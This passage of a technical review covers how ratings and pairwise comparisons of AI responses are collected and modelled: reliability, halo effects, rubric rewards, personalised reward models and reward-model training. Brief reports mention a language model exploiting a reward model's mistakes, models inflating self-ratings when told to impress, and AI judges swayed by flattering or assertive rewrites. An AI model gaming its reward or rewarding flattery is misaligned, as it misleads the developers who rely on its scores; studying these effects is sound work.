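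The same problem occurred when real judges compared the exam essays that Benton and Gallacher used. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) describes an experiment in which one group of examiners compared these essays in adaptive pairs and another in non-adaptive pairs. Reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive scores and 0.72 for the non-adaptive scores. But when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, the preliminary estimate of adaptive reliability was only 0.82. Benton and Gallacher found that the adaptive scores also predicted the pupils' other results less well, with correlations of 0.512 and 0.578, compared with 0.572 and 0.611 for the non-adaptive scores.

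Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found the same pattern. Among sets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, average reliability was 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. They also calculated split-halves reliability by randomly dividing the judges into two groups, scoring the items separately for each group, and correlating the two sets of scores. The median across all sets was 0.79, compared with 0.91 for scale separation reliability. Split-halves reliability underestimates the reliability of scores from the full set of judges, because each group supplies only half the data, but it measures whether different people produce similar scores.

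*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that, in response to the criticism, one platform, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. Pairing similar items is still a sensible way to get more information from each choice, but it is a mistake to calculate reliability as if the pairs did not depend on earlier results. A developer who uses adaptive pairing can check the scores against a separate set of random pairs judged by other people.

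### What changes when people see two responses together

Benton and Gallacher found no improvement in judgement from putting essays side by side, but a study of translation found one specific benefit. For *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, professional translators worked in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or saw two side by side and only said which was better and whether it was much better. The researchers measured agreement about which translation was better with Krippendorff's alpha:

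| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement was highest when annotators marked errors with both translations in view. Just choosing the better translation was barely more reliable than marking errors one translation at a time, although it cost about a third less. Agreement was low throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that the gains were not statistically significant.

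The clearest benefit of showing translators two translations side by side was consistency. If two translations contain the same error, a translator should mark it in both. For Chinese to English, translators marked the same words in both translations 27% of the time when they worked on one at a time, and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the translators had done the one-at-a-time work a year earlier. Consistency also improved, but less, between translations they had not seen together.

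A developer could show a rater two responses together and ask for a separate rating of each. The rater can then treat shared faults alike, and the ratings still record how good each response is. One risk is that a response's rating will depend on what appears beside it. In the English to German study, however, translators marked one system's output twice, alongside different competitors, and its standardised error score was −0.29 the first time and −0.31 the second.

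## Measuring several qualities at once

On scales where an average response scores 0, response A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 for accuracy and 2 for warmth. If raters give the two qualities equal weight, half of them will prefer A overall and half will prefer B. The votes would also split evenly between two identical responses, so overall comparisons don't show whether two responses are identical or have different strengths.

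Overall ratings have the same weakness, because A and B would get the same mark. Ratings by criterion separate them, since A gets the higher mark for accuracy and B for warmth. An overall judgement is enough if the developer wants equal weighting. But if accuracy should count double for medical questions, a developer with separate scores can recalculate, which gives A 4 points and B 2, while one with only overall judgements has to collect new ones.

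### Latent trait models with several qualities

Multidimensional item response theory replaces the single quality in a rating model with several. With two qualities, the model for one criterion is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = a₁ × accuracy + a₂ × warmth − severity_j − threshold_k

Each criterion has its own discriminations, a₁ for accuracy and a₂ for warmth. For a criterion like "gets the facts right", a₂ should be near zero. For "overall helpfulness", both should be positive, so extra warmth can make up for missing accuracy, which is why A and B tie. Factor analysis likewise gives each criterion a separate weight for each quality, but it models continuous ratings.

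A developer who knows in advance which criterion measures which quality can set each criterion's discriminations on the other qualities to zero. Otherwise the developer has to estimate the number of qualities from the data, commonly by using the correlations between criteria. For example, four criteria, two about accuracy and two about warmth, might have a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between the pairs. The eigenvalues of this correlation table, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, are 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the criteria were unrelated, all four would be close to 1. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates random data of the same size and keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding random ones. With 1,000 responses, the second random eigenvalue would be barely above 1, so 1.2 is evidence of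 a second quality.

Researchers can also fit the model with one quality and then with two, and see which better predicts ratings they held back. A third check is to examine the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted ratings. If one quality explains everything the criteria have in common, the residuals on different criteria should be uncorrelated.

### How a halo effect hides a quality

All three tests can go wrong if each rater's overall impression influences their ratings on every criterion. If the four ratings all include the same general impression, which is unrelated to accuracy or warmth and varies as much as the original ratings did, the correlations rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.6, and the eigenvalues become 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second eigenvalue is now well below 1, so parallel analysis finds one dimension although there are still two qualities. Casabianca and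 Beiting-Parrish found that a single dimension fitted four criteria for summaries. The summaries may have differed in only one way, or the raters may have judged them by a general impression.

Having a different person rate each criterion would help, because the impressions would no longer match. The correlations would then be 0.3 and 0.1, and the second eigenvalue would be 1.1. Using different raters would not help if something in the response, such as a confident tone, gave everybody the same impression.

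The best test of halo in AI judges is the August 2026 audit in which Sunkavalli had language models mark school essays. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and measured halo as the average correlation between residuals on different criteria. The registered test compared the models' marks for Brazilian essays with trained people's marks for American ones. In a later check, the models marked two sets of the American essays on the same criteria the people had used.

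| | Language models | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Registered test, different essays | 0.26 (mean) | 0.15 (mean) |
| Same essays, first set | 0.19 (median) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second set | 0.37 (median) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the registered test, models showed more halo than people, but the difference exceeded the required margin of 0.10 by only 0.016. In the check on the same essays, the difference was in the opposite direction, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone person in either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that there might have been no second check if the first result had been the opposite.

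The measure of halo also depends on which raters the statistical model includes. Residual correlations between the same people's marks ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the language models. This is probably because an impression two people share counts as the essay's quality when they are the only raters, but stays in the residuals when eleven language models also help determine the quality estimate. Halo figures from studies with different raters or criteria are therefore hard to compare.

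To reduce the halo, Sunkavalli also asked six cheap models for each mark in a separate request instead of asking for all five at once. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six models. This is encouraging, but random errors in each mark would also weaken the correlations, so a lower halo does not prove that the separate marks are more accurate. A developer could also give people one criterion at a time, but they would have to read each response several times, or the developer would have to hire more of them.

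In October 2026, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* used residuals for a different purpose, to find where ratings differed most from a model's predictions. Eight people and 17 language models had rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The predictions came from a model with one quality value for each summary and one difficulty value for each criterion. The table shows how often the average residual was above the median for that group of raters.

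| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The quality estimates from people and models had a moderate rank correlation of 0.37, but their residuals were almost unrelated (0.09). Among only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the correlation between quality estimates rose to 0.69, while the correlation between residuals stayed at 0.09. People and models can therefore agree fairly well on which summaries are good and still have trouble with different criteria. A single agreement score would not show a developer that the models' consistency ratings, which require checking the summary against the article, need more human review.

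These residuals do not measure halo, and they can't show whether the summaries need a second quality score. A summary that reads well but contradicts its article would get better ratings than predicted for coherence and worse ones for consistency. The analysis used only the size of each residual, so it couldn't distinguish this pattern from ordinary disagreement between raters.

### Criteria as exam questions in reinforcement learning

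Developers also use criteria directly in training. For each prompt they write a rubric, which is a list of requirements such as "mentions the maximum dose", and a language model judges whether each response meets them. The usual reward is the share of available points that the response earns. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria as exam questions instead:

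P(response passes criterion) = F(discrimination × (quality − difficulty))

F is the normal curve. A small neural network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion, so the method works for new rubrics. The reward is the value of a response's quality that best fits all the verdicts on it and a prior assumption that most responses are near average. New verdicts update the network as the language model improves during training.

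With the logistic curve, the weighted total of passes is a sufficient statistic, so two responses that each pass one of two equally discriminating criteria get the same reward. With the normal curve, the reward depends on which one they passed. If the difficulties are 0 and 2, both discriminations are 1 and the prior is standard normal, a response that passes only the easy criterion gets a reward of 0.43 and one that passes only the hard criterion gets 0.62. On medical prompts, the normal curve separated 83% of the pairs of responses that had passed the same number of criteria.

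Yazdani and colleagues trained three small language models and tested each on four sets of prompts. Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of criteria on average after training with the reward, compared with 73.4% after training on points. The gains were largest on hard criteria. The other two models showed practically no difference (−0.2 and +0.1 percentage points). Each condition had only one training run, so a gain of 1.7 percentage points on one model is weak evidence that the reward is better.

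The savings are more convincing. A criterion that every response passes doesn't help identify the best one, and between 52% and 81% of criteria produced the same verdict for a whole group of responses. The method therefore judges one criterion at a time, choosing the one expected to be most informative about the current responses, as an adaptive exam does. Qwen3.5-4B did about as well with half the criteria judged as it did with the ordinary points reward and every criterion judged. Each training step took about a quarter less time on the two datasets where the researchers measured it.

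A criterion can be important without being informative. "Tells the user to call an ambulance" may separate responses poorly because nearly all of them pass, but failing it could be fatal. Each criterion's points reflect its importance, but the item response reward does not use them.

The method also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as one shared quality rises. Yazdani and colleagues tested this assumption and found that the shared quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording, which suggests that those criteria repeat each other rather than measure a second quality. But a rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity would break the assumption. For rubrics with explicit trade-offs like this, Yazdani and colleagues suggest modeling several qualities.

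### Comparing responses on each criterion

The simplest pairwise method is to ask a separate question about each quality, such as which response is more accurate and then which is warmer. Zhao and colleagues did this with the qualities of paintings. Each criterion gets its own Bradley-Terry model. A would beat B on accuracy 88% of the time and lose on warmth 88% of the time, so the results would show that the two responses differ.

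When raters compare two responses on each criterion separately, a rater's severity cancels out within each criterion, even if the rater is much harsher about accuracy than about warmth. A halo effect does not cancel out, because a rater who prefers one response overall may pick it on every criterion. These comparisons also leave the scale for each criterion without a zero point.

### Different weights for different people

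If people care about different things, overall comparisons do contain information about separate qualities. Suppose Lee's weights are 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for warmth, and Hana's are the reverse. Lee values A at 1.8 and B at 0.2, and so prefers A 83% of the time, while Hana prefers B 83% of the time. The votes still split evenly overall, as they would for identical responses, but someone who knows who cast each vote can tell the two cases apart. An ordinary reward model doesn't use information about who voted. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, so such a model learns nearly equal scores for the two styles and suits neither user.

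Factor-based reward models keep the raters' identities:

r = w_rater · f(response)

Here f(response) is a short list of numbers that a neural network calculates from the text, and w_rater is the rater's list of weights. The reward is the weighted sum of these numbers, and training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Several papers proposed versions of this model in 2025. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and *LoRe* learn both f and the weights from comparisons, while *FaST* first identifies features of the responses and then learns only each user's weights. f stays fixed for a new user, so a few comparisons might be enough to learn that user's weights.

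In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features such as length and the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance.

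Refitting only the final layer of an ordinary reward model to each person also failed to beat an unadapted one. This suggests that the factors have to be learned from data that record who made each choice. In a second experiment, the researchers used existing reward models in place of people and kept only examples where at least three models disagreed with the majority. The factor model usually matched or beat the alternatives.

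Real people have been harder to predict. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into an average that everybody shares and a personal difference:

w_rater = w_average + difference_rater

They fitted this model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a large collection of preferences from five countries. On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the reward model they started from. Setting personal differences to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the average weights. Personal weights didn't help even for people with more than 250 comparisons, and they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for new users with five comparisons each.

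Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal differences by creating 60 artificial users with known tastes. Using a user's own weights instead of another user's raised accuracy by about 40 points for the artificial users and roughly zero for the real people. When they added two opposed preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method would probably have found large differences of this kind, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that the reward model does not represent. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to their own tastes.

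The result fits Raj's finding that people in PRISM differ mainly in severity. Severity cancels out of comparisons, so there may be little left to learn from them about how individuals differ. A later section discusses people with opposed preferences, who are a separate case.

Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the software released with *LoRe*. The software stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. *LoRe*'s authors confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures.

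A factor model can predict well without showing what its factors are. If we replace accuracy and warmth with their sum and their difference, A now has 2 and 2, and B has 2 and −2. If Lee's weights become 0.5 and 0.4, Lee still values A at 1.8 and B at 0.2. Every prediction stays the same, so no number of overall comparisons can show whether people were weighing accuracy and warmth or mixtures of the two. Factor analysts call this the rotation problem. Ratings or comparisons on named criteria solve it because they fix which factor is which.

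### Forced choices between qualities

The comparisons so far have been between two responses, but personality tests often ask people which of two statements describes them better. For example, a job applicant might have to choose between "I am always on time" and "I make friends easily", whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could agree strongly with both. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes longer versions, in which people rank three or more statements or pick the most and least accurate.

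The obvious way to score such a test is to give a trait one point whenever the person chooses its statement. With 30 pairs, everybody gets 30 points in total, so a higher score on one trait means a lower score on another. These scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show whether someone is more punctual than sociable, but not whether they are more punctual than anybody else. They also distort the relationships between traits. If a test measures five traits whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between those scores must be −0.25, whatever the people are like.

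Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a solution in 2011, called Thurstonian IRT. As in Thurstone's theory, each statement has a momentary strength, and the person chooses the stronger one. The strength depends on the trait that the statement measures. With a logistic curve and a suitable choice of units, the model is:

log-odds of choosing statement 1 = a₁ × trait₁ − a₂ × trait₂ − threshold

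The same equation can describe AI responses if the rater chooses which of two words suits a response better. Let response X have 2 for both accuracy and warmth and response Y have 0 for both, and let every threshold be 0:

| Choice | Log-odds | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" over "warm" | accuracy − warmth | 50% | 50% |
| "Accurate" over "cold" | accuracy + warmth | 98% | 50% |

The first question measures only the difference between the two qualities, so the excellent response, X, and the average one, Y, look the same. "Cold" has a discrimination of −1 for warmth, which turns the minus sign into a plus, so the second question measures the sum. The sum and the difference together determine both qualities. Unequal discriminations also help, but less. If "warm" had a discrimination of 0.5, raters would choose "accurate" 73% of the time for X and 50% for Y.

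A test with only favourable statements has to rely on this weaker information. In a simulation, *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* found the accuracy of Thurstonian IRT "unacceptable" when the test measured two traits, had few statements or used only positively worded pairs. Adding ordinary ratings made the estimates much more accurate and more stable. With more traits, more statements or pairs worded in opposite directions, the model performed about equally well with or without the ratings. Jansen and Schulze note in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* (2023) that the blocks of three statements in most tests are efficient but simplify the original models.

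Pairing statements with opposite wording creates its own problem, because nobody who wants the job will choose "I am often rude" over "I am always on time". In *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, Bäckström and Björklund (2023) used simulations to compare forced choices with ratings. With many statements and a mix of positive and negative wording, both formats gave the same information about people, including their tendency to present themselves well. They recommend writing statements that sound neither good nor bad, which works in either format.

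### Forced choice against modelled ratings

The alternative to forcing a choice is to collect ratings and model the biases in them. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* (Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches for measuring the Big Five personality traits. It focuses on two biases, the wish to look good and the habit of agreeing with any statement. Because people differ in both, these biases can make two rating scales correlate more strongly than the traits they measure, and can make ratings worse at predicting outcomes measured in other ways. The same problems can arise when people rate a response on five criteria using one form.

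*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, February 2026) made a similar comparison with nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people whose Big Five traits the researchers had chosen, so the correct trait scores were known. The models answered 60 statements, either by rating each on a seven-point scale or by comparing them in 30 pairs and indicating how much better one statement fitted than the other. The researchers matched the statements in each pair to within 0.18 points on a nine-point scale of social desirability. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

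Okada and colleagues scored the ratings with a multidimensional IRT model and the pairs with Thurstonian IRT. When told to impress, the language models shifted their ratings significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of language model and trait. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

Under honest instructions, the ratings usually recovered the invented people's traits more accurately, although most models' scores from the pairs still had an average correlation of at least 0.5 with the true traits. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since there were 60 ratings and only 30 comparisons. IRT scoring alone did not correct the ratings for the wish to look good, because the IRT model had no separate term for it. The results show that well-matched pairs resist deliberate self-flattery better than ordinary ratings do, but they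 don't show how the pairs compare with ratings corrected for it.

Forced choices might reduce halo in the same way. A rater who likes a response can give it top marks for both accuracy and warmth, but has to think about the difference when choosing which is its greater strength. The benefit may not carry over, though, because halo is seldom deliberate and Okada and colleagues studied descriptions of a character rather than judgements of somebody else's work. To find out whether the response is any good, the developer would also need some pairs that mix a good quality with a bad one, such as "accurate" and "cold", and a rater's general liking for the response would affect those choices.

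## Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons

Developers collect judgements mainly to train reward models, so they need to know whether the format changes the trained model. Training on comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between two scores. Training on ratings usually uses regression, in which the network learns to predict the rating itself:

loss = (score − rating)²

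If people rated a response 4 and the network gives it a 3, the loss is 1. With regression, the network therefore learns the level of the ratings as well as their order. Anything else that affects the level also affects what the network learns, including whether Hana or Lee rated the response.

### How often the two formats disagree

The best-known study of this question, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), used language models that are now very weak. Thirteen crowd workers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each response or pair, then turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated response as the winner. These comparisons differed from the direct ones on 59.4% of the pairs.

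| | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those (14.2 / 41.5 = 34%).

The raters and the comparers were different people, who might have disagreed even if they had used the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. By the same rule, the verdicts from the two formats matched 63.1% of the time (40.6% full matches plus half of the 45.0% where only one side called a tie). People who rated therefore disagreed with people who compared about as much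 as the comparers disagreed among themselves. The format may still have had some effect, because two verdicts that each combine three people's judgements should match better than one person's verdict matches a group's. Both scores are poor, since random verdicts with the same proportions of wins and ties as in the two formats would score about 56%.

GPT-3.5 provides better evidence that the format matters, because differences between people cannot explain its results. It judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its verdicts differed on 58% of them. Among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winner was reversed in 38%.

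The reversals were more common when the responses were close in quality. When people's verdicts agreed on a winner, the average gap in ratings was 1.58 points, compared with 1.28 when they disagreed. People also seem to look for different things when they rate responses than when they compare them. In one example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither response managed it. The raters gave the longer response a 1 and two 2s for breaking nearly every rule, and gave the shorter one two 4s and a 5. Yet two of the three people who compared the responses chose the longer one, and one of them found the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison".

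Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two responses shown together. The winner under these ratings differed from the winner under separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Showing responses side by side may therefore change the ratings, but the study does not report how often two rounds of separate ratings would have disagreed.

### When the test uses the same format as the training

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, a small language model generated 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two answers or by rating each separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the small model's win rate.

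| | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People compared the answers | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| People rated the answers | 5.0 | 4.3 |

In each feedback format, the reward model trained on that format had the higher win rate, but the 0.7-point advantage for ratings is too small to count as evidence. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points. The 5.9-point advantage for comparisons is less likely to be due to chance.

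The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge. To check whether the loss function was responsible, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model trained on comparisons beat the one trained on ratings 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5 compared the answers, but lost 42% to 46% when GPT-3.5 rated them. The difference therefore seems to come from the judgements rather than the loss function, although GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data, so the result may simply reflect its own habits.

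This complicates most later research, because reward models are usually tested on comparisons. A reward model trained on comparisons may do better on these tests partly because it has learned how people choose, but a developer whose users see one answer at a time may care more about how people rate answers.

### Both formats on the same responses

NVIDIA produced the first data that allowed a well-matched test of ratings against comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) used a dataset in which three to five people had judged most pairs of responses. Each person rated both responses on five criteria, such as helpfulness and verbosity, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie.

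People rated the responses before comparing them, so their comparisons were not independent of their ratings. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The comparisons still added some information, because people showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, averaged over four categories.

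| Training data and method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five criteria | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The weighted method multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, as if the network had seen a "much better" pair three times. An older method instead requires the score gap to exceed the strength:

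margin loss = −log σ(gap − strength)

If people rate one response much better than another and the network scores it 1 point higher, the weighted loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. The margin method thus gives a large penalty even though the network has ordered the pair correctly, and it performed no better than plain Bradley-Terry. Extrapolation moves the network's weights further in the direction that training on comparisons had already moved them.

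Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as training uses everything people recorded. The 0.3-point gap between ratings (93.0) and weighted comparisons (92.7) could easily be chance, since RewardBench scores have a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report. When they repeated the combined training without 42 prompts that resembled RewardBench prompts, the score fell by 0.4 points, from 93.7 to 93.3.

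A control experiment somewhat strengthens the case for combining the formats. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on helpfulness ratings and trained it further on pairs derived from those ratings, instead of on real comparisons. Its score did not improve (92.9), as one would expect if derived comparisons add no information. The order of training also mattered. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2, probably because Bradley-Terry scores can be far outside the 0 to 4 range of the ratings, so regression starts with very large errors.

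Wang and colleagues found that training a reward model on one criterion worked better than training it on all five, even though they had searched for the weighting of the five that scored highest on RewardBench. Separate criteria are useful for diagnosing a response or changing the weights later, but here they did not help predict an overall preference.

They also trained language models directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Three tests used GPT-4 models as judges:

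| | Judge's task | Real comparisons | Pairs derived from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compare | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard | Compare | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| MT Bench | Rate from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

Real comparisons were clearly better when the judge compared answers, but made almost no difference when it rated them. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with human judges. On Arena Hard, both versions scored below the starting language model's 55.7.

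### Newer evidence

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on NVIDIA's data by both methods, starting from 40 language models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%, so the choice of starting model can matter more than the small differences between formats that Wang and colleagues found. The study does not isolate the effect of the format, because its Bradley-Terry loss ignored the strength of people's preferences and its regression models partly relied on comparisons. To combine the five predicted ratings into one score, Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted people's choices on a validation set.

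Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, had the same annotators rate AI-generated videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in 182,000 pairs, on visual quality, motion and how well the video matched the prompt. Bradley-Terry models trained on the comparisons outperformed regression models trained on the ratings at every training set size. The researchers attribute this to small differences that annotators notice between videos with identical ratings.

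But the test measured how well each reward model predicted the annotators' comparisons of other videos. This favours the reward model trained on comparisons, and more strongly than RewardBench does, because the same group of annotators supplied both the training data and the test answers. It would be useful to know which reward model better predicted the annotators' ratings.

The video study also shows why ties are worth recording. A plain Bradley-Terry model often gave tied videos very different scores. The researchers then used a version of Rao and Kupper's model for ties, with its tie parameter set to 5, which assumes that two equally good videos tie 67% of the time. This model gave most tied pairs similar scores and kept wide gaps between clear winners and losers.

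*SoliReward* (2025), another project on video, favours ratings with only two labels. Five annotators both labelled and compared the same material, and they agreed substantially more on the labels than on the comparisons, where their raw agreement was only 54.67%. The researchers then built training pairs from videos with different labels, much as one can turn approvals into comparisons. Pairs from different prompts worked about as well as pairs from the same prompt, and they let the researchers use prompts that had produced only one video. But pairing a harsh annotator's rejection with a lenient annotator's approval risks bringing differences in severity back into the data.

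Developers still train reward models on comparisons. NVIDIA's follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), weights each comparison by the strength of the preference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot system in production, uses two reward models trained on comparisons. One scores each response alone and guides reinforcement learning. The other takes both responses together as input, and the developers use it as an additional check on whether the language model is exploiting the first reward model's mistakes.

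A reward model's output need not have the same format as the judgements used to train it. *PaTaRM* (2025) uses only comparisons to train a language model to write out a score for a single response. During training, the model scores the chosen and rejected responses several times. It is rewarded when a score for the chosen response is above the rejected response's average, or when a score for the rejected response is below the chosen response's average. A developer can therefore get scores that look absolute without collecting ratings, but the comparisons do not establish what a score of 7 means.

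### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If three answers have true qualities of 1, 2 and 3, a reward model that scores them 1, 10 and 1,000 will still pick the best one. On this view, a reward model does not need the zero point that ratings provide or the exact gaps that Bradley-Terry estimates.

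The order of the scores is enough to pick the best of several answers, but reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose one version of a language model always writes answers that score 2, while another writes answers that score 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The steady version has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Squaring the scores leaves the order of the answers unchanged but makes the averages 4 and 4.5, so training would now favour the erratic version. Doubling every reward also preserves the order, but it halves the relative strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

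The true order is also unobservable, so Sun and colleagues have to connect it to people's choices. They assume that people choose the better response at least half the time, and more often when the gap between the two responses is larger. Both Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry satisfy this assumption. They then prove that a reward model that matches the recorded choices closely enough will usually get the true order right too. But the guarantee only applies if the reward model matches more than 85% of the choices, and the one that Raj tested on PRISM matched only 68%.

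If a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, it can be trained more simply than with Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues propose splitting up each pair, training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a given response won, and using the predicted log-odds of winning as the response's score. This in effect turns a comparison into two ratings, a thumbs-up for the winner and a thumbs-down for the loser. Like counting wins, it ignores which response each one was compared with, but with many randomly chosen pairs, the effect of facing stronger or weaker responses should largely average out.

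The Bradley-Terry model and the classifier were compared in more than 12,000 training runs, using two datasets and six language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models stood in for human annotators, with errors added to their choices. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better when the labels were noisier. At a fixed noise level, the classifier also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

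Human labels in many datasets probably have error rates above 10%, judging by how often Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers disagreed. The simulated errors depended only on the size of the quality gap, but real annotators also have shared biases and personal tastes, which might affect the two methods differently. The reward models were also small, using simple networks or decision trees on a fixed numerical summary of each text.

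In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt. In theory, this is because responses to different prompts differ more in quality, so annotators choose the better one more often. A simulated annotator might choose correctly 67% of the time when the quality of responses to one prompt varies little, and 78% of the time when the variance is four times as large. Consistent with this, the benefit was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar. However, people may find comparisons across prompts harder than simulated annotators do.

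These experiments included no ratings of individual responses, so they cannot show whether a developer should collect ratings or comparisons. They do show that a developer who has only comparisons can train a reward model without the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Comparisons and superficial features

Comparing two responses side by side makes small differences easier to see, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open language models as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes unchanged. The judges changed their verdict in about 35% of cases when comparing the answers and about 9% when scoring each one from 1 to 7.

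The scores may simply have been too coarse to change. In another experiment, on answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, whereas the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. If a judge gives every answer the same score, assertive wording won't affect its scores, but they won't show which answer is better either. Tripathi and colleagues partly addressed this concern by making some answers break one, two or three instructions and then rewriting those answers to sound assertive. The two larger judges' scores still identified the better answer about as well as before, but their comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions.

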